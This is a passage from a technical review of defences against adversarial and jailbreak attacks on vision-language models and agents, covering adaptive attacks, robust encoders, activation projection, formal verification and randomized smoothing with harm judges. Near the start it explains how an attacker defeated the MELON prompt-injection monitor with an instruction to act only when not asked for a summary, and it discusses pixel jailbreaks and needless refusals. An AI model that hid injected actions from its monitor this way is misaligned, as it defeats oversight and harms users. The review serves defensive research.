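Tests of MELON show how an attacker can use knowledge of a defence. MELON is meant for agents, models that take actions such as sending email. It first runs the agent normally and records its actions. It then runs the agent again, replacing the user's request with a harmless request to summarize what the agent has read. If the agent takes the same action both times, the instruction must have come from the text it read, not the user, so MELON raises an alarm. The automated search succeeded 76% of the time without any information about the defence. When given details of how MELON worked, it soon found an instruction that told the agent to carry out the attacker's task unless it had been asked for a summary. The agent then didn't repeat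 the action in the second run, so MELON raised no alarm, and the success rate rose to 95%.

On a selected subset of the tests, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants together succeeded in every case. A failed automated attack is therefore weak evidence that a model is robust, at least for text.

These attackers had plenty of computing power, and the search against the classifiers could see each classifier's confidence score. An ordinary user has neither advantage, so 95% is a poor estimate of how often a casual attempt succeeds. Nasr and colleagues partly agree, saying that classifiers remain useful against unsophisticated attackers. But they wanted to find out whether a defence works at all, and they argue that a defence isn't secure in any strong sense if it can be broken with a day of computing on rented hardware.

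Companies also test on fixed sets, as academic papers do. Nasr and colleagues list documents from 2025 by Meta's Llama team and xAI among the evaluations that reuse known attacks. Nasr and colleagues recommend that companies give human red-teamers the details of every defence in the system.

VLM defences would probably not do any better. Nasr and colleagues found that gradient-based optimization, which attackers use to alter pixels, is still unreliable for text. It works very well for images, so an adaptive attacker has a more effective method against a VLM than against a text-only model.

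### Robust image encoders

Nasr and colleagues single out one kind of training that has given real robustness in the past: adversarial training that computes fresh attacks during training, instead of reusing a stored set. For a VLM with weights $\theta$, image $x$, prompt $t$ and correct answer $y$, it solves:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,t,y)} \Big[ \max_{\lVert \delta \rVert_\infty \le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}(\theta;\, x + \delta,\, t,\, y) \Big]$$

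Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss, which is large when the model gives the correct answer a low probability. The inner maximum is an attack on the current model, and the outer minimum adjusts the weights to withstand that attack. The resulting robustness is specific to the kind of attack used in the inner step.

Malik and colleagues applied this to LLaVA. They replaced its standard image encoder, CLIP, with encoders that had gone through adversarial training. The best of these learned from a very large collection of images and captions. In one version, they also trained the projector and language model against attacks with a budget of 4/255. They then ran a white-box jailbreak attack at much larger budgets, with about 1,200 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text. None of the encoders had any training against jailbreaks. The table gives the number of toxic replies, according to Detoxify:

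| Image encoder | 16/255 | 64/255 | 128/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CLIP | 573 | 503 | 541 |
| FARE (earlier robust encoder) | 274 | 299 | 626 |
| Sim-CLIP (earlier robust encoder) | 238 | 422 | 454 |
| Large-scale robust encoder | 217 | 272 | 271 |
| The same, plus adversarial training of the other parts | 196 | 252 | 261 |

The best version cut toxic replies by about two thirds at 16/255 and by half at the larger budgets. It still gave a toxic reply to roughly one prompt in six. The altered images may not have caused some of those replies, since the prompts were already provocative and the table has no row for unaltered images. FARE did worse than the standard encoder at 128/255, so robustness at one budget does not guarantee robustness at another.

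This test is closer to an adaptive one than most. The defence consists entirely of changed weights, so an attacker who calculates the image on the defended model already accounts for it. However, the attack was standard, and a better search might have succeeded more often. In the same team's captioning tests at 8/255, a stronger attack lowered scores much further. A single run of a common attack lowered the large-scale encoder's caption score from 96.1 to 64.1. The stronger attack, which used several reference captions and retried the images on which earlier attempts had failed, lowered it to 41.6. FARE scored 39.0 under the common attack and 13.0 under the stronger one.

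The protection reduced usefulness modestly. The best version's average caption score on unaltered images was 92.1, compared with 100.3 for standard CLIP, and its accuracy on image questions was 49.4%, compared with 54.5%. However, a developer can't get the protection by adding a robust encoder next to an ordinary one. In models with two encoders, the attack went through the weaker one, and the combination was about as fragile as CLIP alone.

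### Random changes to the image or the question

Adding random noise to the image before the model sees it is much cheaper, as it needs no training. In the tests by Malik and colleagues, noise helped even against an attacker who allowed for it, by maximizing the average loss over $K$ copies of the image with noise $\eta_1, \dots, \eta_K$:

$$\max_{\lVert \delta \rVert_\infty \le \epsilon} \; \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathcal{L}(\theta;\, x + \delta + \eta_k,\, t,\, y)$$

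The team traced the benefit to the encoder's features. They measured how closely the features of an attacked image matched those of the original, on a scale where 1 means both point in the same direction. Noise raised the match from 0.53 to 0.71 for standard CLIP. For their robust model, the match was already about 0.95 without noise, and adding noise made little difference.

That attack was only partly adaptive, and Malik and colleagues recommend noise only as a practical defence against attackers who don't know what the system does to its inputs. They did not test this defence against jailbreaks, which can work without the model misreading anything.

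*PDA* (Xu, Luo and Liu, 2026) varies the text instead. The system rephrases the user's question several times, breaks each version into simple questions about the image, and combines the answers, by vote when there is a fixed list of options. This may help because an image optimized for one wording may fail on another. It too is a defence against misreading, tested on image questions, classification and captioning. An adaptive attacker would optimize the image over many wordings at once, as the attacker above averages over noise. Neither the rephrasing nor the added noise comes with a proof of robustness.

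### Removing harmful directions inside the model

Fu and colleagues intervene in the model's hidden states, also called activations. They recorded those of the middle layers for harmless inputs and for inputs that had led to harmful replies. From these they computed two matrices, $C_b$ for harmless inputs and $C_m$ for harmful ones, which describe how much the activations vary in each direction. They then solved:

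$$C_m u = \lambda\, C_b u$$

A solution $u$ with a large $\lambda$ is a direction in which activations vary a lot for harmful inputs and little for harmless ones. The method removes the 256 directions with the largest $\lambda$ from the activations while the model runs, without changing the model's weights. It also adds back a term based on harmless activations, to limit the damage to normal answers. It does this separately for image and text, then combines the results.

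On Qwen2.5-VL, the success rate fell from 20.0% to 6.6% on JailBreakV and from 36.3% to 8.7% on MM-SafetyBench. For the pixel attack at 16/255 with harmful instructions as targets, it fell from 69.7% to 6.4%. Results for the other model, LLaVA-OneVision, are harder to interpret because the paper gives its starting rate on JailBreakV as 45.7% in one table and 22.0% in another. Qwen2.5-VL's score on a demanding test of image understanding also fell by about 6%. Needless refusals rose from 15.1% to 21.9% on a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous, but barely changed on ordinary questions.

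Fu and colleagues used three standard pixel attacks and describe none of them as designed to defeat the projection. Their own figures suggest that a better attack exists. In a second set of pixel attacks on Qwen2.5-VL, aimed at toxic text, the results were:

| Budget | No defence | With the projection |
|---|---|---|
| 16/255 | 50.1% | 14.1% |
| 32/255 | 59.4% | 5.5% |
| 64/255 | 61.1% | 4.6% |
| No limit | 66.4% | 2.4% |

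Without the defence, the measured success rate rises with the budget. With the defence, it falls, even though a larger budget can't lower the true worst case, as with the panda images. The true worst case with no limit is therefore at least about 14%, and the measured rate is only 2.4% because the search missed more effective images. One explanation is that the attack was suited to the undefended model, and its larger changes pushed the activations further along the directions that the projection removes.

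The projection is a matrix multiplication, so an adaptive attacker with the weights can optimize pixel changes through it as easily as through the rest of the model, and look for ones that work without the removed directions. The method also derives its directions partly from a held-out portion of JailBreakV, so the low attack success rate on that benchmark is better evidence of robustness to familiar attacks than to new ones.

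## Why exact verification does not reach models of this size

Some verification tools certify a network by using its weights to calculate limits that its output cannot exceed for any input within the budget. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, call these tools exact because their proofs don't rely on sampling and so carry no stated chance of error. The limits can still be too loose to show whether the network is robust.

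### Bounding a small network by hand

Interval bound propagation (IBP) replaces every number in the network with a range. Take an input with two values, $x_1 = 2$ and $x_2 = 1$, and an L-infinity budget of 1, so that $x_1$ lies between 1 and 3 and $x_2$ between 0 and 2. The network computes:

$$z_1 = x_1 + x_2, \qquad z_2 = x_1 - x_2, \qquad y = \text{ReLU}(z_1) - \text{ReLU}(z_2) + 0.25$$

ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. Suppose the network refuses whenever $y$ is above 0. For the original input, $y$ is $3 - 1 + 0.25 = 2.25$, so the network refuses.

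IBP works forward one layer at a time:

1. The smallest possible $z_1$ is $1 + 0 = 1$ and the largest is $3 + 2 = 5$. For $z_2$ the limits are $1 - 2 = -1$ and $3 - 0 = 3$.
2. ReLU leaves the range $[1, 5]$ unchanged and turns $[-1, 3]$ into $[0, 3]$.
3. The lower limit on $y$ is $1 - 3 + 0.25 = -1.75$, and the upper limit is $5 - 0 + 0.25 = 5.25$.

The range includes negative values, so IBP can't prove that the network always refuses. The network does always refuse, because the true range of $y$ is 0.25 to 4.25. IBP's lower limit came from combining $z_1 = 1$ with $z_2 = 3$, which no input produces. If $z_1$ is 1, then $x_1$ is 1 and $x_2$ is 0, so $z_2$ is 1. IBP doesn't account for both numbers depending on the same inputs, and this kind of error recurs at every layer.

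### Linear relaxation with branch and bound

A tighter method, CROWN, keeps the inputs in the calculation. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, describe how it encloses each ReLU between straight lines. If $z$ ranges from a negative number $l$ to a positive number $u$, then:

$$\text{ReLU}(z) \le \frac{u}{u - l}\,(z - l)$$

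In the example, $z_1$ is always positive, so its ReLU changes nothing. For $z_2$ the line is $0.75\,(z_2 + 1)$. Substituting it gives:

$$y \;\ge\; (x_1 + x_2) - 0.75\,(x_1 - x_2 + 1) + 0.25 \;=\; 0.25\,x_1 + 1.75\,x_2 - 0.5$$

The right-hand side has a minimum of −0.25, at $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0$. That is much better than −1.75 but still not a proof.

Branch and bound splits the problem into cases. If $z_2$ is at least 0, then $y = 2x_2 + 0.25$, which is never below 0.25. If $z_2$ is negative, then $y = x_1 + x_2 + 0.25$, which is never below 1.25. These cases cover every allowed input, and both give a refusal, so the model refuses every allowed input.

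| Method | Lower limit on $y$ | Proves that the network refuses? |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | −1.75 | No |
| Linear relaxation | −0.25 | No |
| Linear relaxation with one split | 0.25 | Yes |

The leading tool, alpha-beta-CROWN, combines these steps. It adjusts the slopes of the lower lines (alpha) to tighten the limits and adds variables (beta) to account for the splits, so that a graphics processor can handle thousands of cases at once. But each ReLU whose sign is uncertain can double the number of cases, so 30 such ReLUs can produce more than a billion. Verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case.

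Memory is another limit. A single layer with 4,096 inputs and 262,144 neurons needs about 4 gigabytes for its weights, before the tool stores any bounds. Vorobyov and Ilyushin halved peak memory by splitting the calculation between two processors, but had to use IBP for some of the intermediate bounds. This made no real difference to the final bounds for a 256×2 network, but they were off by up to 5.6 for a 256×4 network and up to 792 for a 256×6 network. A second method, which split only the stored weights, left the bounds identical and cut peak memory by 34% to 39% on wide networks. It helps less with branch and bound, where the alpha values take up most of the memory.

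### Lipschitz bounds

A Lipschitz bound is much cheaper to compute. For each layer, the tool finds the largest factor by which the layer can stretch the distance between two inputs, then multiplies the factors together:

$$\lVert f(x') - f(x) \rVert \le L\, \lVert x' - x \rVert, \qquad L = \lVert W_1 \rVert \, \lVert W_2 \rVert \cdots \lVert W_n \rVert$$

Here $\lVert W_i \rVert$ is the most that layer $i$ can stretch an L2 distance, and ReLU never stretches a distance. In the small network, each of the two layers stretches L2 distances by at most $\sqrt{2}$, so $L = 2$. The original output is 2.25, so an attacker must change the input by an L2 distance of at least $2.25 / 2 = 1.125$ to bring the output down to 0.

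That radius is exact because the first layer stretches every direction equally. In a deep network, consecutive layers rarely stretch the same direction most, so the product of their factors overstates the real effect. Twenty layers with a factor of 2 each give $L = 2^{20}$, or about a million, and a certified radius about a millionth of the output margin. Developers can train networks to have small factors. Cullen and colleagues report that Lipschitz methods can be ten times faster than randomized smoothing, but that they support fewer architectures and often give smaller certificates.

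### What goes wrong in a transformer

Transformers, the architecture behind current language models and many image encoders, add an operation called attention. For each token, the model computes a query vector $q$ and compares it with a key vector $k_j$ from every token $j$ it can attend to. The resulting scores become weights $a_j$, which the model uses to average a third set of vectors, the values $v_j$:

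$$s_j = \frac{q \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad a_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_r e^{s_r}}, \qquad \text{output} = \sum_j a_j v_j$$

Here $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors, and the middle step is called softmax. An ordinary layer multiplies uncertain numbers by fixed weights, but attention multiplies uncertain numbers by each other. Suppose $q$ and $k$ are single numbers between −1 and 1. Interval arithmetic puts their product between −1 and 1, even if $q$ and $k are always equal and the true range is only 0 to 1. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) calls an existing bound on these products promising but possibly too loose for real-world models. Lipschitz bounds are also hard to apply, because the effect of changing $q$ grows with the size of $k$, so attention has no fixed stretching factor unless the tool first limits how large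 its inputs can be.

Softmax turns moderate uncertainty about scores into almost total uncertainty about weights. With two tokens whose scores each lie between −1 and 1, the first token's weight can be anywhere from 0.12 to 0.88. If the scores lie between −3 and 3, the range is 0.002 to 0.998, so the bounds do not show which token the model attends to. Some tools replace intervals with zonotopes, shapes that can represent how several numbers vary together. Winninger, Urban and Wei (2025) note in *Scaling Hybrid Constrained Zonotopes with Optimisation* that zonotopes also handle softmax imprecisely, and that a more expressive kind of set has so far needed solvers whose running time grows exponentially.

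Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026), in *Vertex-Softmax*, solved one part of the problem exactly. Given a separate range for each score, they find the lowest possible value of any fixed weighted sum of the softmax outputs. The minimum always occurs with every score at one end of its range. That leaves $2^K$ combinations for $K$ tokens, but they proved that only $K + 1$ of them need checking. They then tested the method on small attention models that classify handwritten digits, counting only images that the model classified correctly:

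| Task | Image tokens | L-infinity budget | Certified by CROWN | Certified with Vertex-Softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 16 | 0.02 | 73.8% | 91.6% |
| 0 or 1 | 16 | 0.03 | 20.3% | 77.8% |
| 0 or 1 | 16 | 0.05 | 0.2% | 26.0% |
| 0 or 1 | 49 | 0.03 | 46.5% | 92.5% |
| All ten digits | 16 | 0.02 | 3.3% | 12.9% |
| All ten digits | 16 | 0.03 | 0.1% | 1.2% |

The improvement is large, but certificates still become rare when the task has ten answers instead of two, and a language model chooses each token from a vocabulary of many thousands. In a separate test on artificial attention problems, the certified share fell from 18% with 4 tokens to 0.7% with 16 and to zero with 32 or more. More tokens don't always make certification harder, since the 49-token digit model did better than the 16-token one. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi also proved that no method can do better from the score ranges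 alone, so further progress has to come from tracking how the scores depend on each other and on the values. Branch and bound can recover some of that information, but it took 268 to 395 seconds per case on selected small attention models, while the new method took less than a tenth of a second.

A VLM is harder still to verify because it generates its reply one token at a time. The bounds are already wide when the model picks its first token, because they have passed through the image encoder and the layers that combine image and text. If the system always picks the highest-scoring token, and the lower bound on one token's score is above the upper bounds on all the others, the first token is certain. Otherwise the tool has to follow every token that might come first, and each becomes part of the input for the next step. With just two candidates at each of 20 positions, there are $2^{20}$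 possible replies, more than a million. The tool could merge the candidates into one range of embeddings, but then the next step starts with wider intervals. If the system samples tokens at random, the tool must bound the probabilities of whole replies. It must also prove how the judge would label them.

### What the tools have verified so far

The best public evidence on scale comes from an annual competition. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, ran 13 tools on cloud machines of equal cost. The winner, alpha-beta-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, either by proving the property or by finding a counterexample. These are some of its results:

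| Network | Parameters | What may vary | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | All pixel values of a 32 by 32 image, by 1/255 | 123 of 200 proved |
| VGG16, an image classifier | 138 million | From one pixel to all 150,528 values | 18 of 18 proved |
| Image generators, each joined to a network that checks its output | 500,000 to 68 million | Five input numbers | 8 proofs and 12 counterexamples in 21 problems |
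| Text filters | About 4,000 | 30 numbers that represent a sentence | 418 proofs and 662 counterexamples in 1,080 problems |

The two vision transformers are the closest of these to part of a VLM, but they are tiny. They have two or three layers, divide an image into 4 or 16 patches, and classify only about 60% of unaltered images correctly. They also replace layer normalization, a standard component, with one that is easier to verify. Each problem had a 100-second time limit. The 200 problems exclude most images that an attack could break and those that a simple method could easily certify, so 123 out of 200 is not a certified accuracy.

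Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 images, usually in about a second each. That result is hard to check because the designers had removed the images with known counterexamples, which left little chance of catching a false proof. On other problems in the main track, the organizers marked ten of ACT's results as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample. They want tools to produce proofs that other software can check, but do not yet require it.

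Qwen2.5-VL-7B, one of the smaller VLMs in the attack tests, has roughly 7 billion parameters, over 90,000 times as many as the larger of these transformers. A typical VLM also processes hundreds of visual tokens, and the bounded jailbreak attacks on VLMs used budgets of 16/255 or more. Qi and colleagues' objection that certification would take too much computation therefore holds for this kind of method. It applies less to randomized smoothing, which treats the model as a black box.

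Parameter count is only part of the obstacle. VGG16 has about 1,800 times as many parameters as the larger vision transformer, yet alpha-beta-CROWN proved every VGG16 property. But VGG16 has no attention layers, and some of the problems let only one pixel change. Most proofs took less than half a minute, but three took about 18 minutes each. Ladner and colleagues do not give the size of the pixel changes, so these results can't be compared with the attack budgets.

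Faster software development may not help much either. A team built the runner-up, Vibecheck, in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. It solved 3,108 problems, nearly as many as the winner, but proved only 111 of the 200 vision-transformer cases.

Training a network to be easy to verify helps, but it lowers accuracy. One set of competition problems used small convolutional networks trained this way on 32 by 32 images. At a perturbation budget of 2/255, one network classified 83.5% of images correctly and was certified robust on 66.0%. For a network with the same design trained for 8/255, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%. Even with 1,000 seconds per image, the verification tool ran out of time on up to 14% of the images, depending on the network.

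### What these methods could still verify

The text filters are the best evidence that exact methods could contribute to a safety system. Each is a two-layer network that sorts sentence embeddings into two classes. One was trained on questions about whether the user is talking to a robot, the other on medical queries. Their designers suggest using such verified filters to screen inputs for larger models. For each test sentence, they generated many rewordings, embedded them and drew the smallest box around the embeddings. The tool then had to prove that the filter labels every point in the box correctly.

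The two best tools settled all 1,080 cases within the limit of 20 seconds per case, so verifying a network this small is practical. The filters did less well, since 61% of the boxes contained a point that the filter got wrong. Such a point may not correspond to any real sentence. Even when a proof succeeds, a rewording that nobody generated may fall outside the box. The proof also does not cover the large language model that computes the embeddings. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* acknowledges a similar limitation of certificates that start from embeddings when the input is text. Chen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models That Walk the Talk*, propose a framework for formal fairness certificates, motivated by attacks that replace words with synonyms.

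A small image guard would have the same gap. A developer could verify a two-layer classifier that reads an image encoder's output, but a guarantee about pixels would also need bounds on the encoder. The competition's vision transformers suggest that encoders of normal size are too large for this. The projector is easier to verify. In LLaVA it is a single matrix, so a tool can directly calculate its largest stretching factor and use it to turn any bound on the encoder's features into a bound on the visual tokens.

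Exact methods can also handle larger networks when only a few numbers vary, as with the image generators. A developer might use them to check that changing an image's brightness never alters a guard's decision, but an attacker who can edit individual pixels has no reason to stick to such changes.

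## Randomized smoothing with a harm judge

Randomized smoothing derives its certificate from a vote over noisy copies of an input. For a VLM, each vote is a judge's label, either harmless or harmful.

### How far a small change can move the vote

Let $f(x)$ be the label that one run of the model and the judge gives for the image $x$, while the text of the request stays fixed. The smoothed system adds Gaussian noise $z$ to every pixel value and returns the more probable label:

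$$g(x) = \arg\max_{c} \; P\big(f(x + z) = c\big), \qquad z \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

Let $p$ be the probability that a randomly drawn noisy image gets a harmless label. An attacker who changes the image by $\delta$ moves the centre of the cloud of noisy images but doesn't change $f$. Each noisy image therefore keeps the same chance of a harmless label, and only how often it is drawn changes. If $\delta$ is small compared with the noise, the old and new clouds overlap almost completely, so $p$ can't change much.

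Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, worked out the exact limit. They looked for the worst possible $f$, meaning the one that loses the most harmless votes among all those that start with a share of $p$. After the attack, the noisy image $x + z$ is more likely than before by a factor of:

$$\exp\!\left(\frac{\delta \cdot z}{\sigma^2} - \frac{\lVert \delta \rVert_2^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

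This factor grows the further $z$ points in the direction of $\delta$. The worst $f$ therefore labels only the images furthest in that direction as harmful, so the boundary between the labels is flat and perpendicular to $\delta$. Only an image's position along $\delta$ matters, and in units of $\sigma$ that position follows the standard normal distribution.

Let $\Phi(t)$ be the probability that a standard normal number is below $t$, and $\Phi^{-1}$ the inverse function. Before the attack, the harmless labels cover all positions up to $\Phi^{-1}(p)$. The attack moves the cloud towards the boundary by $\lVert \delta \rVert_2 / \sigma$, so the share of harmless votes afterwards is at least:

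$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\lVert \delta \rVert_2}{\sigma}\right)$$

That is above one half as long as the change is smaller than the certified radius $R$:

$$\lVert \delta \rVert_2 < R = \sigma\, \Phi^{-1}(p)$$

For example, with $p = 0.90$ and $\sigma = 0.5$ on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, the radius is $0.5 \times 1.28 = 0.64$. The guaranteed share falls steadily on the way there:

| L2 size of the change | Lowest possible share of harmless votes |
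|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 0.2 | 81% |
| 0.4 | 68% |
| 0.64 | 50% |
| 0.8 | 37% |

The proof assumes nothing about $f$, which can be a network of any size or design. It can also be random, which matters because VLMs usually sample their replies. Any processing after the noise is added, such as resizing the image, counts as part of $f$. Cohen and colleagues also proved that the vote share alone cannot certify a larger radius, because it cannot rule out the worst-case $f$. A real model is unlikely to be that bad, so its true radius may well be larger.

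More noise gives a larger radius for the same vote share, but it also makes the picture harder to recognize. Cohen and colleagues trained image classifiers on noisy pictures to reduce this problem. Even so, on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, accuracy on unaltered images fell from 67% at a noise level of 0.25 to 57% at 0.5 and 44% at 1.0. At the 0.5 level, 37% of images were both correctly classified and certified to a radius of 1.0.

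### Replacing the unknown probability with a safe estimate

Nobody can calculate $p$ exactly for a large model. A tester can only run the system on $n$ noisy copies and count the harmless votes, $k$. The share $k/n$ may be too high by luck, which would make the radius too large. The tester therefore uses the Clopper-Pearson lower bound:

$$\underline{p} = \inf\{\, p : P(\text{Binomial}(n, p) \ge k) > \alpha \,\}$$

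This bound is the largest true probability at which the chance of getting $k$ or more harmless votes is at most $\alpha$. Suppose all ten of ten votes are harmless and $\alpha$ is 0.001. A true probability of $p$ produces that result with probability $p^{10}$, so the bound is $0.001^{1/10} = 0.501$, barely enough for a certificate. Nine harmless votes out of nine give a bound of 0.464, which is too low for a certificate. With 929 harmless votes out of 1,000, the bound is about 0.90, so a system with a measured harmless share of about 93% can be certified at the radius in the example above.

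The error level $\alpha$ describes the procedure, not any single result. Voráček (2024) explains in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* that confidence intervals give no guarantee about an individual estimate once it has been computed. With $\alpha = 0.001$, the sampling has at most a 0.1% chance of producing a radius that is too large. Certifying 40 requests this way carries at most a 4% chance of at least one such error. The tester also has to fix the number of samples in advance. Drawing more because the first batch fell short would add another chance of error, so the total could exceed $\alpha$, although Voráček gives other procedures that allow for this.

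Cohen and colleagues used a small batch of votes to pick the most likely label and a separate, larger batch to bound its probability, so that the same chance results could not affect both steps. A harm certificate can skip the first batch, because the tester knows beforehand that "harmless" is the only label worth certifying.

### From a reply to a vote

Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, applied this method to VLMs. If every distinct reply were its own label, two refusals with different wording would count as votes for different outcomes, and hardly any reply would win a majority. They therefore put a judge between the model and the vote:

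1. Fix the text of the request and make $n$ noisy copies of the image.
2. Give the VLM each noisy copy with the same text and collect $n$ replies.
3. Have the judge, another language model, label each reply harmful or harmless.
4. Count the labels, compute the Clopper-Pearson bound for the majority label and convert it into a radius.

The certificate covers only changes to the image, so it doesn't apply if a user alters even one word of the request. Seferis and colleagues mention adding noise to the text's embeddings as a possibility, but they don't do this in their experiments.

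They describe two further versions. One is for robots that a VLM controls through a short list of commands, such as moving the base forward, opening the gripper or raising the arm. Each command is a label, and the judge has to correct typing errors at most. The smoothed robot carries out the command with the most votes.

The other version groups replies by meaning. The system stores the first reply with one vote. The judge then checks whether each new reply means the same as a stored one. If it does, the stored reply gains a vote. Otherwise, the system stores the new reply with one vote. After the last reply, the system returns the stored reply with the most votes.

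This version returns an actual answer, but the guarantee is harder to justify. The smoothing proof requires a fixed rule that labels each noisy copy on its own, whereas here a reply's group depends on which replies came earlier. This dependence doesn't matter if "means the same" sorts all possible replies into groups that don't overlap. Real judgements of meaning don't always do this, because a vague reply can match two precise ones that contradict each other. Open questions may also produce so many groups that none has more than half the votes. Even a stable meaning may be unsafe, because a harmful answer can win the vote just as consistently as a harmless one.

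### What the experiment measured

Seferis and colleagues ran LLaVA 1.6 on the harmful requests that Qi and colleagues had used in their attacks, with a noise level of 0.5, an error level of 0.001, and up to 10,000 noisy copies per request. The judge was the 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, an open language model from Google. Much of the paper examines how few copies would be enough, and it reports large reductions in the number needed.

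Of the four randomly chosen requests whose results are plotted individually, three received a certificate. The fourth did not, because LLaVA gave mostly harmful replies to the noisy images. Smoothing can show that an attacker can't overturn a refusal with small changes to the image, but it can't make the model refuse in the first place.

Seferis and colleagues report that the certified radius, averaged over all the requests, was similar to the radii that image classifiers achieve. They repeated the test with noise levels of 0.25 and 1.0 and with a second VLM, Llama 3.2 11B, whose votes were more often close to unanimous. They also paired each request with a matching picture from MM-SafetyBench. They didn't use that benchmark's own requests, partly because LLaVA's replies to them often contained nothing harmful.

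In these tests the harmful request is in the text, which the noise doesn't change. A harmless majority therefore shows mainly that LLaVA refuses the written request when it comes with a very noisy picture. If the harm were in the picture and the text were neutral, a harmless vote could mean only that the model couldn't make out the picture. The paper doesn't test how well LLaVA answers ordinary questions from such images, and it doesn't mention training the model on noisy ones. A system that refuses everything would be judged harmless on every sample and so get the largest radius the sample size allows.

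The paper's conclusion describes the experiment as "provably defending" against leading attacks. Seferis's earlier workshop paper, *Scaling Randomized Smoothing to state-of-the-art Vision-Language Models*, also reports defending against a recent attack. Neither paper gives attack success rates with and without smoothing. The longer paper describes computing the radius "on their image", meaning Qi and colleagues' picture, and does not identify any result as coming from an image an attacker had already altered. The claimed defence therefore seems to rest on the theorem, which covers an attacked image only if it lies within the radius of the original, and Qi and colleagues' pixel budgets allow much larger changes.

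Running the attacked images through the smoothed system as well would have been easy. If the votes had stayed harmless, that would have been evidence of protection beyond the certified radius, though only against attackers who ignore the noise. Cohen and colleagues did attack their smoothed classifier directly, to see how closely the certified radius matched the distance at which the classifier actually failed.

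### When the judge makes mistakes

The votes come from the judge, so the certificate by itself covers only the judge's label. To say anything about actual harm, a tester has to get from $q$, the probability that the judge calls a reply harmless, to $p$, the probability that it really is harmless. Seferis and colleagues assume that the judge is wrong with the same probability $e$ on both kinds of reply. Then:

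$$q = p\,(1 - e) + (1 - p)\,e, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad p = \frac{q - e}{1 - 2e}$$

If $q$ is 0.80 and $e$ is 0.10, then $p$ is 0.875. Equal error rates pull the vote towards an even split, so the true majority for "harmless" is larger than the observed one. Seferis and colleagues conclude that a tester who knows only that $e$ is below one half can use $q$ in place of $p$ and still get a valid radius.

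The algebra is correct, but the formula requires the judge's actual error rate, and the paper introduces $e$ as an upper limit on that rate. The formula's result rises with $e$, so using an upper limit overstates $p$. If the tester uses 10% when the true error rate is 2%, the formula gives 0.875 instead of the correct 0.81.

The assumption of equal error rates is a bigger problem. The proof replaces the probability that the judge passes a harmful reply with its overall probability of being wrong, and the two can be very different. Let $m$ be the share of harmful replies that the judge passes and $f$ the share of harmless replies that it flags (from here on, $f$ is an error rate, not the labelling rule). Then:

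$$q = p\,(1 - f) + (1 - p)\,m, \qquad p = \frac{q - m}{1 - f - m}$$

This is the same correction that testers can apply to attack success rates, but for harmless replies. Suppose the judge passes 40% of harmful replies and never flags a harmless one. A measured 0.90 then means:

$$p = \frac{0.90 - 0.40}{1 - 0.40} \approx 0.83$$

Out of 1,000 replies, 833 are harmless and 167 are harmful, and the judge passes 67 of the harmful ones. It labels more than 93% of the replies correctly, and both of its error rates are below one half. Yet at a noise level of 0.5, the radius computed from $q$ is 0.64, a third larger than the 0.48 computed from the actual share of harmless replies.

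With the same judge, the uncorrected formula can even certify harmlessness when most replies are harmful. If the judge labels 60% of replies harmless, the formula gives a radius of 0.13, although only a third of the replies are harmless.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, derive the condition under which a judge's raw score is too high. Applied here, $q$ overstates $p$ whenever:

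$$p < \frac{m}{m + f}$$

When the judge's two error rates are equal, the right-hand side is one half, so the measured share of harmless replies doesn't overstate the true share as long as most replies are in fact harmless. If the judge never flags harmless replies, the right-hand side is 1, and the measured share is too high unless every reply is harmless.

Measured judges fall on both sides. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, tested four safety judges on 50 harmful and 50 harmless replies. They then had a language model rewrite the replies as stories, which didn't change how people labelled them. The last column applies the condition above to their error rates:

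| Judge | Style of reply | Harmful replies passed | Harmless replies flagged | $q$ overstates $p$ when $p$ is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 9B | Original | 50% | 10% | 0.83 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | Story | 70% | 4% | 0.95 |
| HarmBench | Original | 12% | 22% | 0.35 |
| HarmBench | Story | 36% | 14% | 0.72 |
| WildGuard | Original | 2% | 12% | 0.14 |
| WildGuard | Story | 12% | 6% | 0.67 |
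| Llama Guard 3 | Original | 4% | 12% | 0.25 |
| Llama Guard 3 | Story | 2% | 18% | 0.10 |

The value is above 0.5 for ShieldGemma in both styles, and for HarmBench and WildGuard on stories, so the share measured with these judges can be too high even when most replies are harmless. With ShieldGemma's error rates for stories, a measured share of 0.90 would correspond to a true share of 0.77 and a radius of 0.37.

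Google built ShieldGemma on Gemma 2 (*ShieldGemma*, 2024), so it belongs to the same model family as the judge in the smoothing experiment. Its error rates may still be quite different, because Seferis and colleagues used the general-purpose model with a short instruction. That instruction includes the reply but not the request, so the judge could easily miss a reply that is harmful only as an answer to a particular question. Seferis and colleagues expect a strong judge to have "near-perfect accuracy" but report no measured error rate.

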